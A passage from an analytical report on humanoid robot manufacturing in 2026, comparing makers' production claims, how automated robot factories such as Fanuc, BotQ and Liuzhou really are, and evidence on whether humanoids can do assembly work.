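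The market researcher Smart Analytics Global, which Zhang cites, estimates that AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, about 5,900. Unitree's founder Wang Xingxing says the company has made 10,000 to 20,000 of its G1 model since May 2024. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, and many of its buyers are universities and developers. So Unitree, too, has shown that it can produce a smaller machine in volume.

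### Plans without output

Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean owner of Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that it aimed to be able to build 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028. Boston Dynamics makes a four-legged robot and one that unloads lorries as well as the humanoid Atlas, so it's unclear how many of the 30,000 would be humanoids.

The Chinese carmaker XPeng said in November 2025 that it aimed to begin mass production of its humanoid, IRON, by the end of 2026. "Mass production" has no fixed threshold and can mean a few hundred robots in this industry. In December 2025, 1X, which makes the home robot NEO, agreed with the investment firm EQT to make up to 10,000 robots available between 2026 and 2030 to companies EQT owns. The 10,000 is an upper limit on orders, not a plant's capacity. Even if EQT's companies took every robot, they would average 2,000 a year.

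The table covers the makers with either a stated capacity or a published count.

| Maker and site | Stated capacity | Start date | Latest known output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million a year, eventually | Announced October 2026 | Several hundred a week in August 2026 | Owens; Lambert |
| Tesla, Texas | 10 million a year, long term | Under construction | None | Zhou |
| UBTech, Liuzhou | Over 10,000 a year | 12 September 2026 | No count for the plant; UBTech sold 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026 | Gasgoo |
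| PrimeBOT, contract manufacturers in China | 240 a day | Launch on 20 September 2026 | 10,000 home robots by 8 November 2026 | Xinhua; Yicai Global |
| AgiBot, all sites | No figure | Already running | 15,000 robots of all kinds by June 2026 | Gasgoo |
| Unitree, all sites | No figure | G1 since May 2024 | About 5,900 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 | Zhang |
| Hyundai and Boston Dynamics, United States | 30,000 a year | Planned by 2028 | None | Hyundai's January 2026 announcement |

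### Why the counts can't be added or ranked

A small humanoid is much easier to build than a large one. A robot half as tall with the same proportions weighs about an eighth as much. Its limbs are also half as long, which halves the leverage of that weight, so a knee or shoulder needs only about a sixteenth of the torque. Small, cheap motors and simple gears are then good enough, a fall does less damage, and a worker can lift the whole robot onto a bench with one hand. The small robot may not need the scarce parts of a full-size humanoid, such as large precision gears and screws.

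UBTech's full-size robots were 6% of the humanoids it sold in the first half of 2026 but brought in 46% of its revenue. Even if all the remaining revenue had come from the 15,202 smaller humanoids, their average price would have been less than $7,000, a fourteenth of the price of a large one. A plant could therefore make many times as many robots by switching to a smaller model, with no more work and fewer of the parts that are hard to get.

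Industry totals include different mixes of these machines. Smart Analytics Global put AgiBot's 8,400 robots at 44% of the world market, which implies a total of about 19,000. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 for China alone in the same six months. Both put China's share of the world total at about 97%, but their totals differ by a factor of about two.

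UBTech's smaller robots could account for most of the gap. The lower total leaves fewer than 5,000 robots for all companies other than AgiBot and Unitree, so it can't include most of UBTech's 16,123. UBTech counts its smaller robots and claims first place worldwide by units sold, while Smart Analytics Global puts AgiBot first. Each ranking may be correct under its own definition. PrimeBOT will make such rankings even less useful, because AgiBot's totals for the second half of 2026 could more than double if analysts include its home robots.

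Makers and market researchers also count robots at different stages. AgiBot and PrimeBOT announce robots built, market researchers estimate robots shipped, and UBTech reports robots sold. A robot can pass through all three stages within a day, as the Genie G2 did, or sit in a warehouse for months. The most useful single figure for judging whether robots could take over factory work is the number of full-size robots sold to customers outside the maker's own group. UBTech's figure of 921 comes closest, and Tesla and Figure publish nothing comparable.

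### Nearby suppliers

PrimeBOT could go from 10 robots a day to 240 in 37 days partly because it didn't have to build a factory. Lens Technology, a maker of glass and metal phone parts, assembles the robots on contract, and a car wiring manufacturer is another contractor. These companies already had factory halls, trained workers and purchasing departments. When a part turns out badly, an engineer in Shanghai or Shenzhen can often visit the supplier the same day and have a corrected batch within the week.

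Tesla, by contrast, is developing its own supply of parts for Optimus. According to an earnings call transcript published by AllMind, Musk called the robot the hardest product to scale that Tesla has ever made, because everything in it is new. He said an electric car could use existing suppliers for its wheels, mirrors and windscreen, but for Optimus "there is no supply chain", so Tesla has to create one or make the parts itself. It also plans to make some of the circuit boards for Optimus 4. Figure has made a similar choice with its actuators, hands and batteries.

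Musk's statement holds for Tesla's own designs but not for humanoids in general, since Chinese makers evidently find suppliers. According to Zhou, Tesla is itself looking to China's supply chain for mass production. The Chinese plants also draw on foreign companies. UBTech planned the Liuzhou line with simulation software from the German company Siemens, and the two developed the plant's production management system together.

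Tesla's stated capacity of a million robots depends on dozens of new part lines, and a delay in one can hold up all production. A Chinese assembler can add capacity faster by signing another contractor, but it shares its gear and screw makers with rivals that are expanding at the same time. If these companies are all counting on the same share of a supplier's output, they can't all reach their stated capacities at once.

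We can't infer much about closure from either arrangement, because the robot needs the same parts in both cases. When a company brings a supplier's line into its plant, the line's workers move there too, unless machines replace them.

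## Finding out which factory jobs robots do

One way to find out who or what does the work in a plant is to audit each station, from the dock where parts arrive to the bay where finished robots leave. Output figures don't show this. At each station, the auditor notes whether a person or a machine picks up the part, joins it to the next, checks the result and deals with faults. Companies tend not to mention who deals with faults, but a machine that runs alone until it jams still needs a person nearby.

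The next step is to count hours. For a line that runs at a steady pace, the sum is short:

human hours per robot = people at work in the plant × cycle time in hours

If 60 people are at work and a finished robot leaves the line every half hour, each robot takes 30 hours of human work. The 60 should include the people who repair rejects, stock shelves and maintain the machines, because the line would stop without them.

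The number of robots in a factory doesn't show which jobs they do. NPR (2019) visited a Volvo plant in South Carolina where robots outnumbered workers 300 to 200 in the first of three buildings, but people still did much of the final assembly. It also matters who describes the work. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, spoke of a "fleet" of its humanoids at work in BMW's South Carolina plant. When Fortune (2025) checked with BMW, a spokesperson described a single robot that, until sometime in March, had only practised picking up and placing parts in off-hours. BMW could correct Adcock's claim because it owned the plant, but when a robot maker describes its own factory, there is usually no second party to ask.

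### Fanuc's arms that build arms

Robots have helped to build robots for more than 40 years. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) reported that the Japanese company Fanuc was using many robots to assemble motors in a new factory. Fanuc makes industrial arms, the jointed machines that weld and paint cars, along with the motors, controllers and machine tools that go with them. Its European president, Shinichi Tanzawa, said in *Leading by example* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2021) that more than 4,000 robots worked in Fanuc's own factories, and that robots in one of them were assembling new robots.

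According to Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories*, robots tend die-casting machines, trim the castings, load and unload lathes, measure pressed parts and paint. In the factory for servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive a motor, they do every step from mounting the circuit boards to the final test. People work where the parts are heavy or the fit is delicate, assembling machine-tool spindles and the heavy units of moulding machines with collaborative robots, which are arms designed to be safe next to a person. For the factory that makes Fanuc's robot arms, the company describes automatic transport and testing but does not say whether people or robots do each assembly step.

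Fanuc's machining plants can run without people for long periods, including nights and weekends (about 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning). But these plants cut metal, which suits unattended work unusually well because a clamp holds each part in a known position, the program never changes, and a robot can feed the machine from a stack of blanks until the stack runs out.

Most of the people who remain are engineers. According to Tanzawa, some plants have only a handful of people, who get an automatic alarm on their phones when something goes wrong. Tilley, an automation expert at McKinsey, reports four workers per shift at one Fanuc plant in Oshino where robots produce robots. In GE's account of a visit to Fanuc, seeing a worker on the floor was so unusual that the whole group of visitors turned to look.

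Four workers on each of three eight-hour shifts work a total of 96 hours a day. If the plant finished 50 arms a day, each arm would take about two hours of human labor. That figure would cover only one building, though. Fanuc lists 13 factories on its Oshino campus, including separate ones for motors, castings, sheet metal and paint, and people work in those too. A company can make its hours per robot look very low by counting only the labor in its most automated building.

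Fanuc took a long time to get this far, even with simple products. *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* traces the history of the company's plant that makes steel cabinets for robot controllers. The plant opened in 2000 with robots cutting, bending, welding and painting, but handling the parts was inefficient and the line often stopped for short periods. In a second building, from 2011, Fanuc gave the robots cameras and put small stocks of parts between the machines, so that a brief stop at one did not halt the next. A third building, from 2016, added checks on bending angles and welds. In 2022 the company reopened the first building with a new layout, wireless devices to avoid trouble with cables, and machines that clean the bending tools automatically. Even then, the stated goal was only to run for long hours "with minimal staff".

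Short stoppages matter because they add up along the line. If each machine jams once in 100 hours, a line of 20 machines jams every five hours on average, and a line of 150 jams every 40 minutes. A humanoid has many more parts than a steel cabinet, and some are soft cables that don't stay where a machine puts them.

Fanuc's robots do a good deal of level 4 work, since they cast, machine and assemble components. Its machine tools also supply a little of level 5. People still do some of the assembly, so Fanuc has not clearly completed level 3 across its product range. None of the robots in these accounts is a humanoid.

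### ABB's "fully automated" plant

The Swiss-Swedish company ABB opened a robot factory in Shanghai in December 2022 and called it fully automated. ABB also says that people work alongside the robots there, "even sharing tasks". Before construction, it planned a computer model of the plant for its managers, engineers, operators and maintenance experts to use. ABB evidently uses "fully automated" to mean that machines are present at every stage, not that the factory runs without people.

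The robots in ABB's plant drive screws, assemble parts and handle materials. The plant has separate work cells instead of a fixed line, and self-driving mobile robots carry parts between the cells. This lets ABB build its whole range of robots in one plant, and a stopped cell doesn't necessarily halt the others. The plant belongs at level 2. We can't calculate how many human hours it takes to build an ABB arm without knowing how many people work on a shift.

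### BotQ: fixed machines and a plan for humanoids

Figure uses fixed machines at BotQ for the two automated jobs it explains in most detail. The first is greasing the gearboxes in the actuators, which is automated for quality. The teeth wear if there is too little grease, and the gear drags or leaks if there is too much. Figure says an automatic dispenser puts a measured amount in the right place far more accurately than a worker with a grease gun can.

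For the battery cells, the reason is speed. If the pack uses common cylindrical cells of about 18 watt-hours each, it needs nearly 130 of them. At one robot an hour, the station has to pick up, scan and test a cell every 28 seconds. At 12,000 robots a year on a single shift, it would have less than five seconds for each.

Figure planned for humanoids to start carrying goods and assembling some key components at BotQ in 2025. But there seems to be no published evidence that a humanoid did regular production work there in 2025 or 2026, and the company's list of where its finished robots go does not include the plant's own production lines.

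Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ*, from the spring of 2026, suggests the same thing. The tour included humanoids that greeted visitors, tidied a mock living room and did burpees in test bays. It also covered BotQ's assembly line, battery line and custom cell-testing machine, but didn't mention humanoids working on any of them. Adcock said the lines would "eventually" run with the lights out and only robots building robots. Figure had a few hundred humanoids on the campus at the time, so it had robots it could have tried on the lines.

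Figure's best-documented factory work has been at BMW. According to BMW Group, the Figure 02 completed a pilot in the body shop, and the Figure 03 will move on to sequencing, or putting parts in the order the line needs them. It's a little surprising that Figure has shown its robots in a customer's plant and not in its own factory, BotQ, where its engineers are next door. This may be because a customer's plant brings revenue and better publicity, or because there is little carrying to do at BotQ. Suppose each robot built there requires 20 deliveries of parts to the line, at three minutes each. At one robot an hour, the deliveries would keep just one humanoid busy.

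The human hours are harder to estimate. Figure says its production software runs on more than 150 networked workstations. If one person worked at each and the factory made one robot an hour, each robot would take about 150 human hours, plus the time of support staff. Some workstations may be unattended test rigs, so the real number could well be half that.

The same count helps show how long the plant runs, which can't be determined from Figure's hourly rate. Staffing 150 posts day and night takes just over four crews on 40-hour weeks, or about 630 people. According to Sourcery, the whole company had roughly 500 employees, and many of them write software or design hardware. BotQ can't have been running all its lines around the clock unless Figure hires a lot of agency workers or leaves many workstations unattended.

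BotQ is therefore at level 2 because of its fixed machines, and there's no public evidence that its humanoids have reached level 1.

### RoboFab and the 90-hour robot

Agility gave the one number that most of its rivals leave out. According to The Robot Report, it said in 2023 that RoboFab would employ more than 500 workers when running at its full capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year. If each works 1,800 hours a year, then

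500 × 1,800 ÷ 10,000 = 90 human hours per robot

The result is only a rough guide, because both inputs are round minimums from a plan. It covers everyone employed at the plant, presumably including supervisors and technicians as well as assemblers, but excludes Agility's other offices and all of its suppliers.

Agility also planned to use Digits in the plant to move, load and unload plastic totes, as they do for customers. OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, wrote that RoboFab would rely on Digits "to build robots" in addition to 500 human employees. So the 90 hours are what would remain after the Digits had done their share. Level 1 work leaves most of the labour in place, because moving totes is a small part of what people do in a plant where they also fit joints, route cables and test legs.

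The hours per robot also rise steeply when a plant runs far below capacity, as RoboFab does. If 50 people there built 70 robots in a year, each robot would take nearly 1,300 hours. Some of that time would go to waiting, training and reworking early units, and would shrink as output grew. A company could therefore report a large fall in labour per robot even if robots had taken over no jobs. A fair test of automation would compare two periods with similar output.

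The 2023 accounts describe plans and don't give the number of Digits. RoboFab is at level 1 if the Digits work there as Agility intended.

### Liuzhou, where humanoids stack and unstack

The humanoids that handle materials at Liuzhou are UBTech's own Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, which Gasgoo describes as working next to human operators. Kanchwala reports that automated vehicles and driverless forklifts move robots between assembly, testing and storage. These wheeled machines make the long trips because they are cheaper and can't fall over, and the humanoids handle the boxes at either end.

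Collaborative arms and workers do the final assembly at benches that rotate 360 degrees. The bench turns each side of the robot toward the arm or the worker, so nobody has to walk around the robot or reach over it. The same bench can also hold a Walker and then a different model, the Cruzr, which would be difficult on a conveyor built for one body shape.

The reports on the opening don't say how many people work there. With a ten-minute cycle time, each person on shift adds ten minutes of labour to every robot. A hundred people would mean about 17 hours per robot, and the plant would need 540 people to match the 90 hours planned for RoboFab. A visitor who counted the people on one shift could therefore learn more than from UBTech's announcement, as long as the line was running at its stated pace.

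### XPeng, Apptronik and Agile Robots

Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (October 2026) credited XPeng with the world's first automated factory where robots build humanoids, and said that automated production of its IRON robot had begun. UBTech had made nearly the same claim about a factory in Liuzhou a month earlier. These descriptions could fit a line where robot arms tighten screws beside a hundred workers, or one with no workers. One would need a list of the XPeng plant's stations and the number of people on a shift to tell where it falls between level 1 and level 3.

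Apptronik, a Texas company, announced a more specific plan in February 2025. The contract manufacturer Jabil would build Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, and test new Apollos in its own factory before they went to customers. The jobs included sorting, inspection, bringing parts to the line, placing them in fixtures and some sub-assembly, so the plan covers level 1 and a little of level 2. This is a sensible test, because someone at the factory can fix a robot that fails, but it may save little labour. If each new Apollo worked for 40 hours at half a person's speed before shipping, it would replace 20 hours of human work.

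The German company Agile Robots is more open about its limits. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes production lines near Munich where robots assemble other robots, including a humanoid called Agile ONE, while people still build the hands and do the final assembly. That puts the plant at level 2. The jobs left to people matter because hands are among the most expensive parts of a humanoid and final assembly includes installing the cables.

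| Plant | Humanoids | Other robots and machines | People | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc, Japan | None | Cast, machine, paint, test, much assembly | Some joint assembly, engineering, repairs | 2 to 3, with much of level 4 |
| ABB, Shanghai | None | Drive screws, assemble, carry | Shared tasks, operation, maintenance | 2 |
| Figure, BotQ | No published production work | Grease gearboxes, test and load battery cells | Probably most assembly | 2 |
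| Agility, RoboFab | Move totes (plan) | Not described | More than 500 at full capacity (plan) | 1 (plan) |
| UBTech, Liuzhou | Stack, unstack, load, carry | Help with final assembly, carry, store | Work beside the robots | 2 |
| Agile Robots, near Munich | Not described | Assemble parts of robots | Hands and final assembly | 2 |
| Apptronik and Jabil | Carry, sort, some sub-assembly (plan) | Not described | Not described | 1 to 2 (plan) |
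| XPeng | Not described | "Automated" production | Not described | Unclear |

### Why fixed machines often beat humanoids

Figure has more reason than almost anyone to show humanoids at work, yet it chose a grease dispenser and a robotic station for cells. Both jobs repeat the same short movement thousands of times. A specialized machine needs only the joints for that movement, and its rigid frame holds the part in the same place each time. It doesn't have to find the gearbox with a camera or keep its balance while it applies the grease. A humanoid would use some 30 joints, each of which adds a small error and could break down, and it would still need the grease gun that Figure wanted to get rid of.

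Humanoids also have to stop to recharge. Figure's robots run for four to five hours on a charge and take in two kilowatts through their feet, so refilling the 2.25-kilowatt-hour battery takes a little over an hour. Covering four posts without a break therefore requires about five robots, whereas fixed machines can stay plugged in. When a humanoid breaks down, however, another can walk over and take its post, while a broken fixed station stays idle until a technician repairs it. Adcock says the handover takes about 30 seconds in a routine battery change.

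Supporters of humanoids reply that products change. Rebuilding a fixed station for a new model might cost $100,000. Figure had built about 1,000 Figure 03s when it finished designing the next model. Spread over that many robots, the rebuild would cost $100 per robot for each station. Over 50,000 robots, it would cost $2. A humanoid would need new training and testing after a redesign, but no new frame or fixtures of its own, so it could be cheaper for a company that redesigns its robot every year or two and builds few of each model.

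Low volume also favors humanoids because one humanoid can do several jobs that would each leave a fixed machine mostly idle. Suppose a line has 15 jobs of three minutes each, at different stations. If the plant builds one robot an hour, a fixed machine for each job would be idle for 57 minutes out of 60, while a single humanoid could walk between the stations and do all 15 jobs. If the plant builds one robot every four minutes, the jobs would need at least a dozen humanoids, each staying at one or two stations nearly all the time. A bolted-down arm could then do most of these jobs faster, without needing legs. The case for humanoids on the line is therefore strongest in a small plant with a new product, and weakens as the plant approaches the volumes that the makers advertise.

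Humanoids also compete with ordinary industrial arms, which can switch jobs with a new program and gripper. ABB's separate cells and UBTech's turning benches already handle several models without using humanoids for assembly. But these arms can't leave their stations, which leaves humanoids the jobs that are spread around a building and too irregular for a vehicle or conveyor, such as emptying mixed boxes, feeding machines that need attention a few times an hour, and clearing up after a fault. Whether humanoids can also do assembly depends on how reliably they handle small parts and cables, and how long they take to learn each new job.

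## Testing whether humanoids can do assembly work

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, humanoids broke human records at 100, 400 and 1,500 metres and in the high jump. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) reports these results and discusses why humanoids still have trouble getting into factories. Assembly mostly tests the hands, rather than the motors and balance tested in a race.

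Judging whether a humanoid can do an assembly job requires its success rate per operation (a single step, such as plugging in a connector), its speed compared with a trained person's, how many times an hour someone has to step in, how many hours a day it works, and the time between breakdowns. A robot can do well on one of these measures and badly on others, for example by never failing but taking a minute over each screw, or by working fast but needing a technician next to it all day.

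Long hours can partly make up for low speed. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but can work 20 hours a day. At a third of a person's speed, 20 hours of robot work equal 6.7 hours of human work, or most of a shift, and at a tenth they equal two hours. On an assembly line, a robot that takes three times as long as a person also needs two more robots working alongside it to keep up with the other stations.

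A success rate means little without the number of attempts. After n attempts with no failures, one can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. A robot that makes thirty perfect insertions could still have a failure rate of almost 10%, and it takes about 3,000 perfect insertions to show a success rate of at least 99.9%. At 27 seconds each, one robot could finish those in less than 24 hours of continuous work, so a company with hundreds of humanoids could easily run this test.

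### Why assembly is harder than moving boxes

A robot can put a box on a shelf even if it misplaces it by a centimetre. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's previous model had to place sheet-metal parts to within 5 millimetres. A bearing may fit its seat with a gap of a few hundredths of a millimetre, about a hundred times smaller than the sheet-metal tolerance.

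People can't aim that precisely either. They rest the part on the rim of the hole, tilt it, slide it until they feel the edge drop in, then straighten it and push. If the part is slightly crooked, it wedges, and pushing harder wedges it tighter. To work the same way, a robot has to measure small forces at its wrist or fingertips and correct its movement within a fraction of a second.

Fitting screws and connectors also requires a sense of touch. A screw that starts at an angle cuts its own thread and may pass the final test but come loose later. A half-seated plug looks almost the same as one that has clicked into place. Cables are harder to handle because they have no fixed shape. A cable routed through a robot's elbow needs enough slack for the arm to bend, but it must not get pinched in the joint. A pinched cable can work for days before it breaks. Soft materials in general leave little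 margin for error. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric, where too much force distorts the material and too little fails to grip it.

Robot makers can remove some of this work by changing the design. UBTech's new industrial humanoid, the Walker S3, has 66% fewer wiring harnesses and 50% fewer screws than its predecessor, according to 快科技's *优必选发布全新一代人形机器人Walker S3* (2026), and UBTech says its final assembly is 40% less complex. But a simpler robot is also easier for people and fixed machines to build, so humanoids won't necessarily do a larger share of the work.

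### How small errors add up

Suppose that final assembly takes 300 operations and that each succeeds 99% of the time. About 5% of the robots (0.99^300) would be faultless. Raising the success rate to 99.9% per operation would increase that share to about 74%. Cutting the number of operations by 40%, to 180, while keeping the 99% success rate would increase it to only 16%.

Noticing errors helps much more. The table assumes that a robot retries once when it notices a failure, with the same chance of success, and calls a person if it notices a second failure.

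| Success per attempt | Faultless robots, no checking | Robot notices half its errors | Robot notices 95% of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 46% |
| 99% | 5% | 22% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 86% | 98.5% |

In the 99% row, a robot that noticed 95% of its errors would need human help about once for every 37 robots it built, which is much better than the 5% result without checking. A humanoid with mediocre hands could therefore do useful assembly work if it were good at telling when it had failed.

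Some failures are much easier to notice than others, though. A camera can see a dropped screw, but detecting a half-seated plug may require an electrical test. Retrying can also do damage, for example when a robot pushes again on a plug with a bent pin. The table treats errors as independent, but they often cluster, because one bad batch of parts or one misaligned camera can cause dozens. Clustering leaves more robots faultless at the same average error rate.

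BotQ's first-pass yield roughly indicates how reliable humanoids would have to be. If all the faults behind an 80% yield came from 300 operations, each operation left an uncorrected fault about once in 1,300 times. BotQ achieved this with its current mix of people and fixed machines, and with inspections, while the product was still new.

### Connectors in the laboratory and at CATL

Rivière and Denain reviewed what robots of any shape could do as of February 2026. The best insertion result they cite is a 100% success rate with four rigid connectors: a USB stick, HDMI, DisplayPort and USB-C, at 27 seconds per insertion. If a humanoid had 60 such connectors, plugging them in would take 27 minutes. That would be fast enough for a plant that builds one robot an hour, but a plant with Liuzhou's ten-minute cycle time would need three robots just to plug in connectors.

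Other skills were slower or less reliable. A system from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, threaded shoelaces through eyelets with 83% success at about a fifth of human speed. A robot from the US company Physical Intelligence unlocked a door with a key, also at about a fifth of human speed, and averaged about 52% on a set of household challenges that included this one. Neither company showed that its robot could do the same with other shoes or locks. A robot at Berkeley positioned planks for a simple shelf, but a person drove all the screws.

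No robot had tried to connect the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and the robot's own hand blocks the view. A humanoid's torso is probably at least as cramped. The field moves fast, so today's best robots may well do better than these ten-month-old results, but the gap in early 2026 was large.

The Chinese battery maker CATL has the strongest factory result. It uses a humanoid called Xiaomo to plug high-voltage test connectors into finished battery packs, a job that exposes workers to some danger. Pandaily's *World's First* reports a success rate above 99%, the pace of an experienced worker and three times the daily output. At the same pace, the extra output must come from longer hours, presumably about 24 a day instead of eight.

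The connectors hang on flexible cables, which makes them harder to insert than the rigid connectors in the laboratory test. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL* describes how Xiaomo adjusts its force as it inserts a connector, checks the connection and reports anything abnormal. Xiaomo therefore has the ability that matters most in the table above. The job also suits the robot because an electrical connection is easy to test and the sockets are on the outside of the pack.

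The numbers in Monika's *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing* come from CATL's own press release, dated 18 December. A success rate "above 99%" could mean one failure in 101 attempts or one in 10,000, and a manufacturer that wanted to give a humanoid 300 such operations would need to know which. Still, CATL's result is good evidence that a humanoid can do one real assembly operation at a useful speed in a factory.

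### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure's trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is the best-documented test of a humanoid on a production line. In each cycle, the Figure 02 robot moved three sheet-metal parts from racks to a fixture, and ordinary industrial arms then welded them. Figure set three targets: a cycle time of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading; correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles; and no human interventions during a shift.

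Figure reports that its robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours over an 11-month deployment. At three parts per cycle, that makes about 30,000 cycles, which matches the 30,000 cars the robot helped produce. An average cycle took about 150 seconds, so the robot handled about 24 loads an hour, when the target pace would have allowed 43. It may have spent much of that time waiting for parts or for the welding arms, so it wasn't necessarily too slow.

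Judging by the hours, regular production took up about six of the 11 months. The robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, so 1,250 hours are 125 shifts, or 25 weeks. This fits Figure's mention of "six months of daily runtime". Fortune reported that until March 2025 the robot had only practised in off-hours.

Figure has not published its placement accuracy or the number of interventions, as Assembly Magazine noted. At the average pace, a 99% success rate would still mean two or three failed loads per shift, which the robot would have had to correct itself to meet the target of no interventions. The number of interventions is therefore more informative than the accuracy. If a technician had to reset the robot every half hour, the trial saved almost no labour.

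The Figure 03's sequencing job at Spartanburg is more varied. BMW announced it on 25 June 2026, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI*. According to Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, parts arrive unsorted in large containers, the robot sorts them into a trolley in the right order, and an automated vehicle takes the trolley to the workers who fit them.

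Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) explains why this is harder than loading sheet metal. The parts may shift or turn in their container or partly hide one another, so the robot can't repeat a fixed movement. It also has to step sideways while holding a thin-walled part in both hands, and then pull a heavy cart. The work is still materials handling, because people fit the parts, but it is useful experience for a robot that might one day supply parts to the line at BotQ.

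Figure gives no speed or success rate for the new job. BMW's head of logistics, Ulrich Wieland, told the New York Times in August that humanoids are "still slower than humans" but improving quickly. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* quotes him and describes trials at other carmakers. Mercedes is testing Apptronik's humanoids for sorting and handling components, and Hyundai plans to have its robots organise parts for human assemblers. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs.

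Carmakers, who have more experience automating assembly than almost anyone, are giving humanoids the work around the assembly line first. Cost may be part of the reason. Ben Armstrong of MIT's Industrial Performance Center called humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", since simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs.

TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) reports that UBTech unveiled the robot on 29 November 2026 with an operating time of eight hours. 快科技 lists gains over earlier UBTech technology of 22% in the precision of hand movements, 46% in recognition accuracy and more than 50% in how efficiently the robot adapts to new tasks. None of these figures compares the robot with a worker. If the old hand was usually off by a millimetre, for example, a 22% gain would leave it off by about 0.8 millimetres,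 which is accurate enough to handle boxes but not bearings.

### A test in 30 unfamiliar homes

In the most informative recent experiment with a humanoid, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 2026 and had its Figure 03 robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots ran Helix 2.5, a new version of Figure's AI model, and succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. With that many trials, chance alone could shift that rate by about five percentage points either way.

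According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention made the trial a failure. The robots had practised the three tasks elsewhere, but not in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the robot look less reliable at single movements than it is. If it tidied a room of 14 toys 56% of the time, it would succeed with each toy about 96% of the time, including any retries, since 0.96^14 is about 0.56. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes the robot missing an object, changing the angle of its hand and trying again. But at 96% per operation, a robot would almost never complete 300 assembly operations without a failure. To raise its success rate to 99.9%,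 its failure rate would have to fall about 40-fold.

A factory is in some ways a much easier place for a robot to work than an unfamiliar home. The same parts arrive at the same bench every day, the lighting doesn't change and engineers can train the robot on that exact job, so the 56% is not a forecast for factory work. But factories demand more precision and speed. A folded towel can be a few centimetres out of place, and the robot in Figure's video took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

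The test is relevant to how quickly a humanoid could learn a new factory job. Without pretraining on Figure's large collection of recorded human activity, the same robot with the same task data succeeded only 9% of the time. 爱范儿 also reports that Helix 2.5 matched its predecessor's success rate with half as much task data, even though the older model had trained at its test site. If this carries over to factories, humanoids in a plant that changes its product every year would need less retraining each time, which was the main argument for using them there.

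### Do robots need a sense of touch?

Figure expects more data and larger models to close most of the remaining gap. Adcock has said that the company is "largely constrained by data and compute" (Modern Robotics, *Leader spotlight*, 2026). Figure's *Project Go-Big* set out a plan to train robots on vast amounts of video filmed from people's point of view. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was similarly optimistic in March 2025, when he called humanoids "a few-years-away problem" (quoted in Scientific American).

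In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, Rodney Brooks argued that this approach collects the wrong data. Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only after engineers had found good ways to represent them. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, a method that grew out of telephone engineering. Touch has no such tradition, because nobody has had a good way to record, store and replay it. Video shows how a hand moves but not how hard it presses.

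An experiment at Umeå University in Sweden illustrates how much touch matters. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, failed to pick up a dropped match and needed about four times as long, although she could still see normally and feel with the rest of her hand. According to Brooks, a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks also doubts that learning to map what a robot senses directly to its next action is enough, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

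Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but Huang and Adcock have larger commercial interests in the opposite view.

Figure's results in the 30 homes count against the broad claim that learning from people's movements won't work. Adding recorded human activity produced a large gain, from 9% to 56%. But towels and toys are where one would expect such a gain. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson's observation that folding laundry needs only a simple pinch, good eyesight and a precision of one to three centimetres. The tests in the homes didn't include the tight fits and hidden connectors for which Brooks thinks touch is essential.

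Figure has also moved towards Brooks's position on sensors. *Scaling Helix* describes feeding measured forces into Figure's model to give it "a basic sense of touch". *Introducing Helix 02* describes adding the Figure 03's fingertip sensors and palm cameras to the model's inputs. With these, the robot has unscrewed a bottle cap, taken a single pill from a box and sorted metal parts from Figure's own plant, in demonstrations that the company calls "early", according to The Decoder. Figure and Brooks still disagree about whether a robot can learn to use such sensors mostly from recordings that contain little or no touch data.

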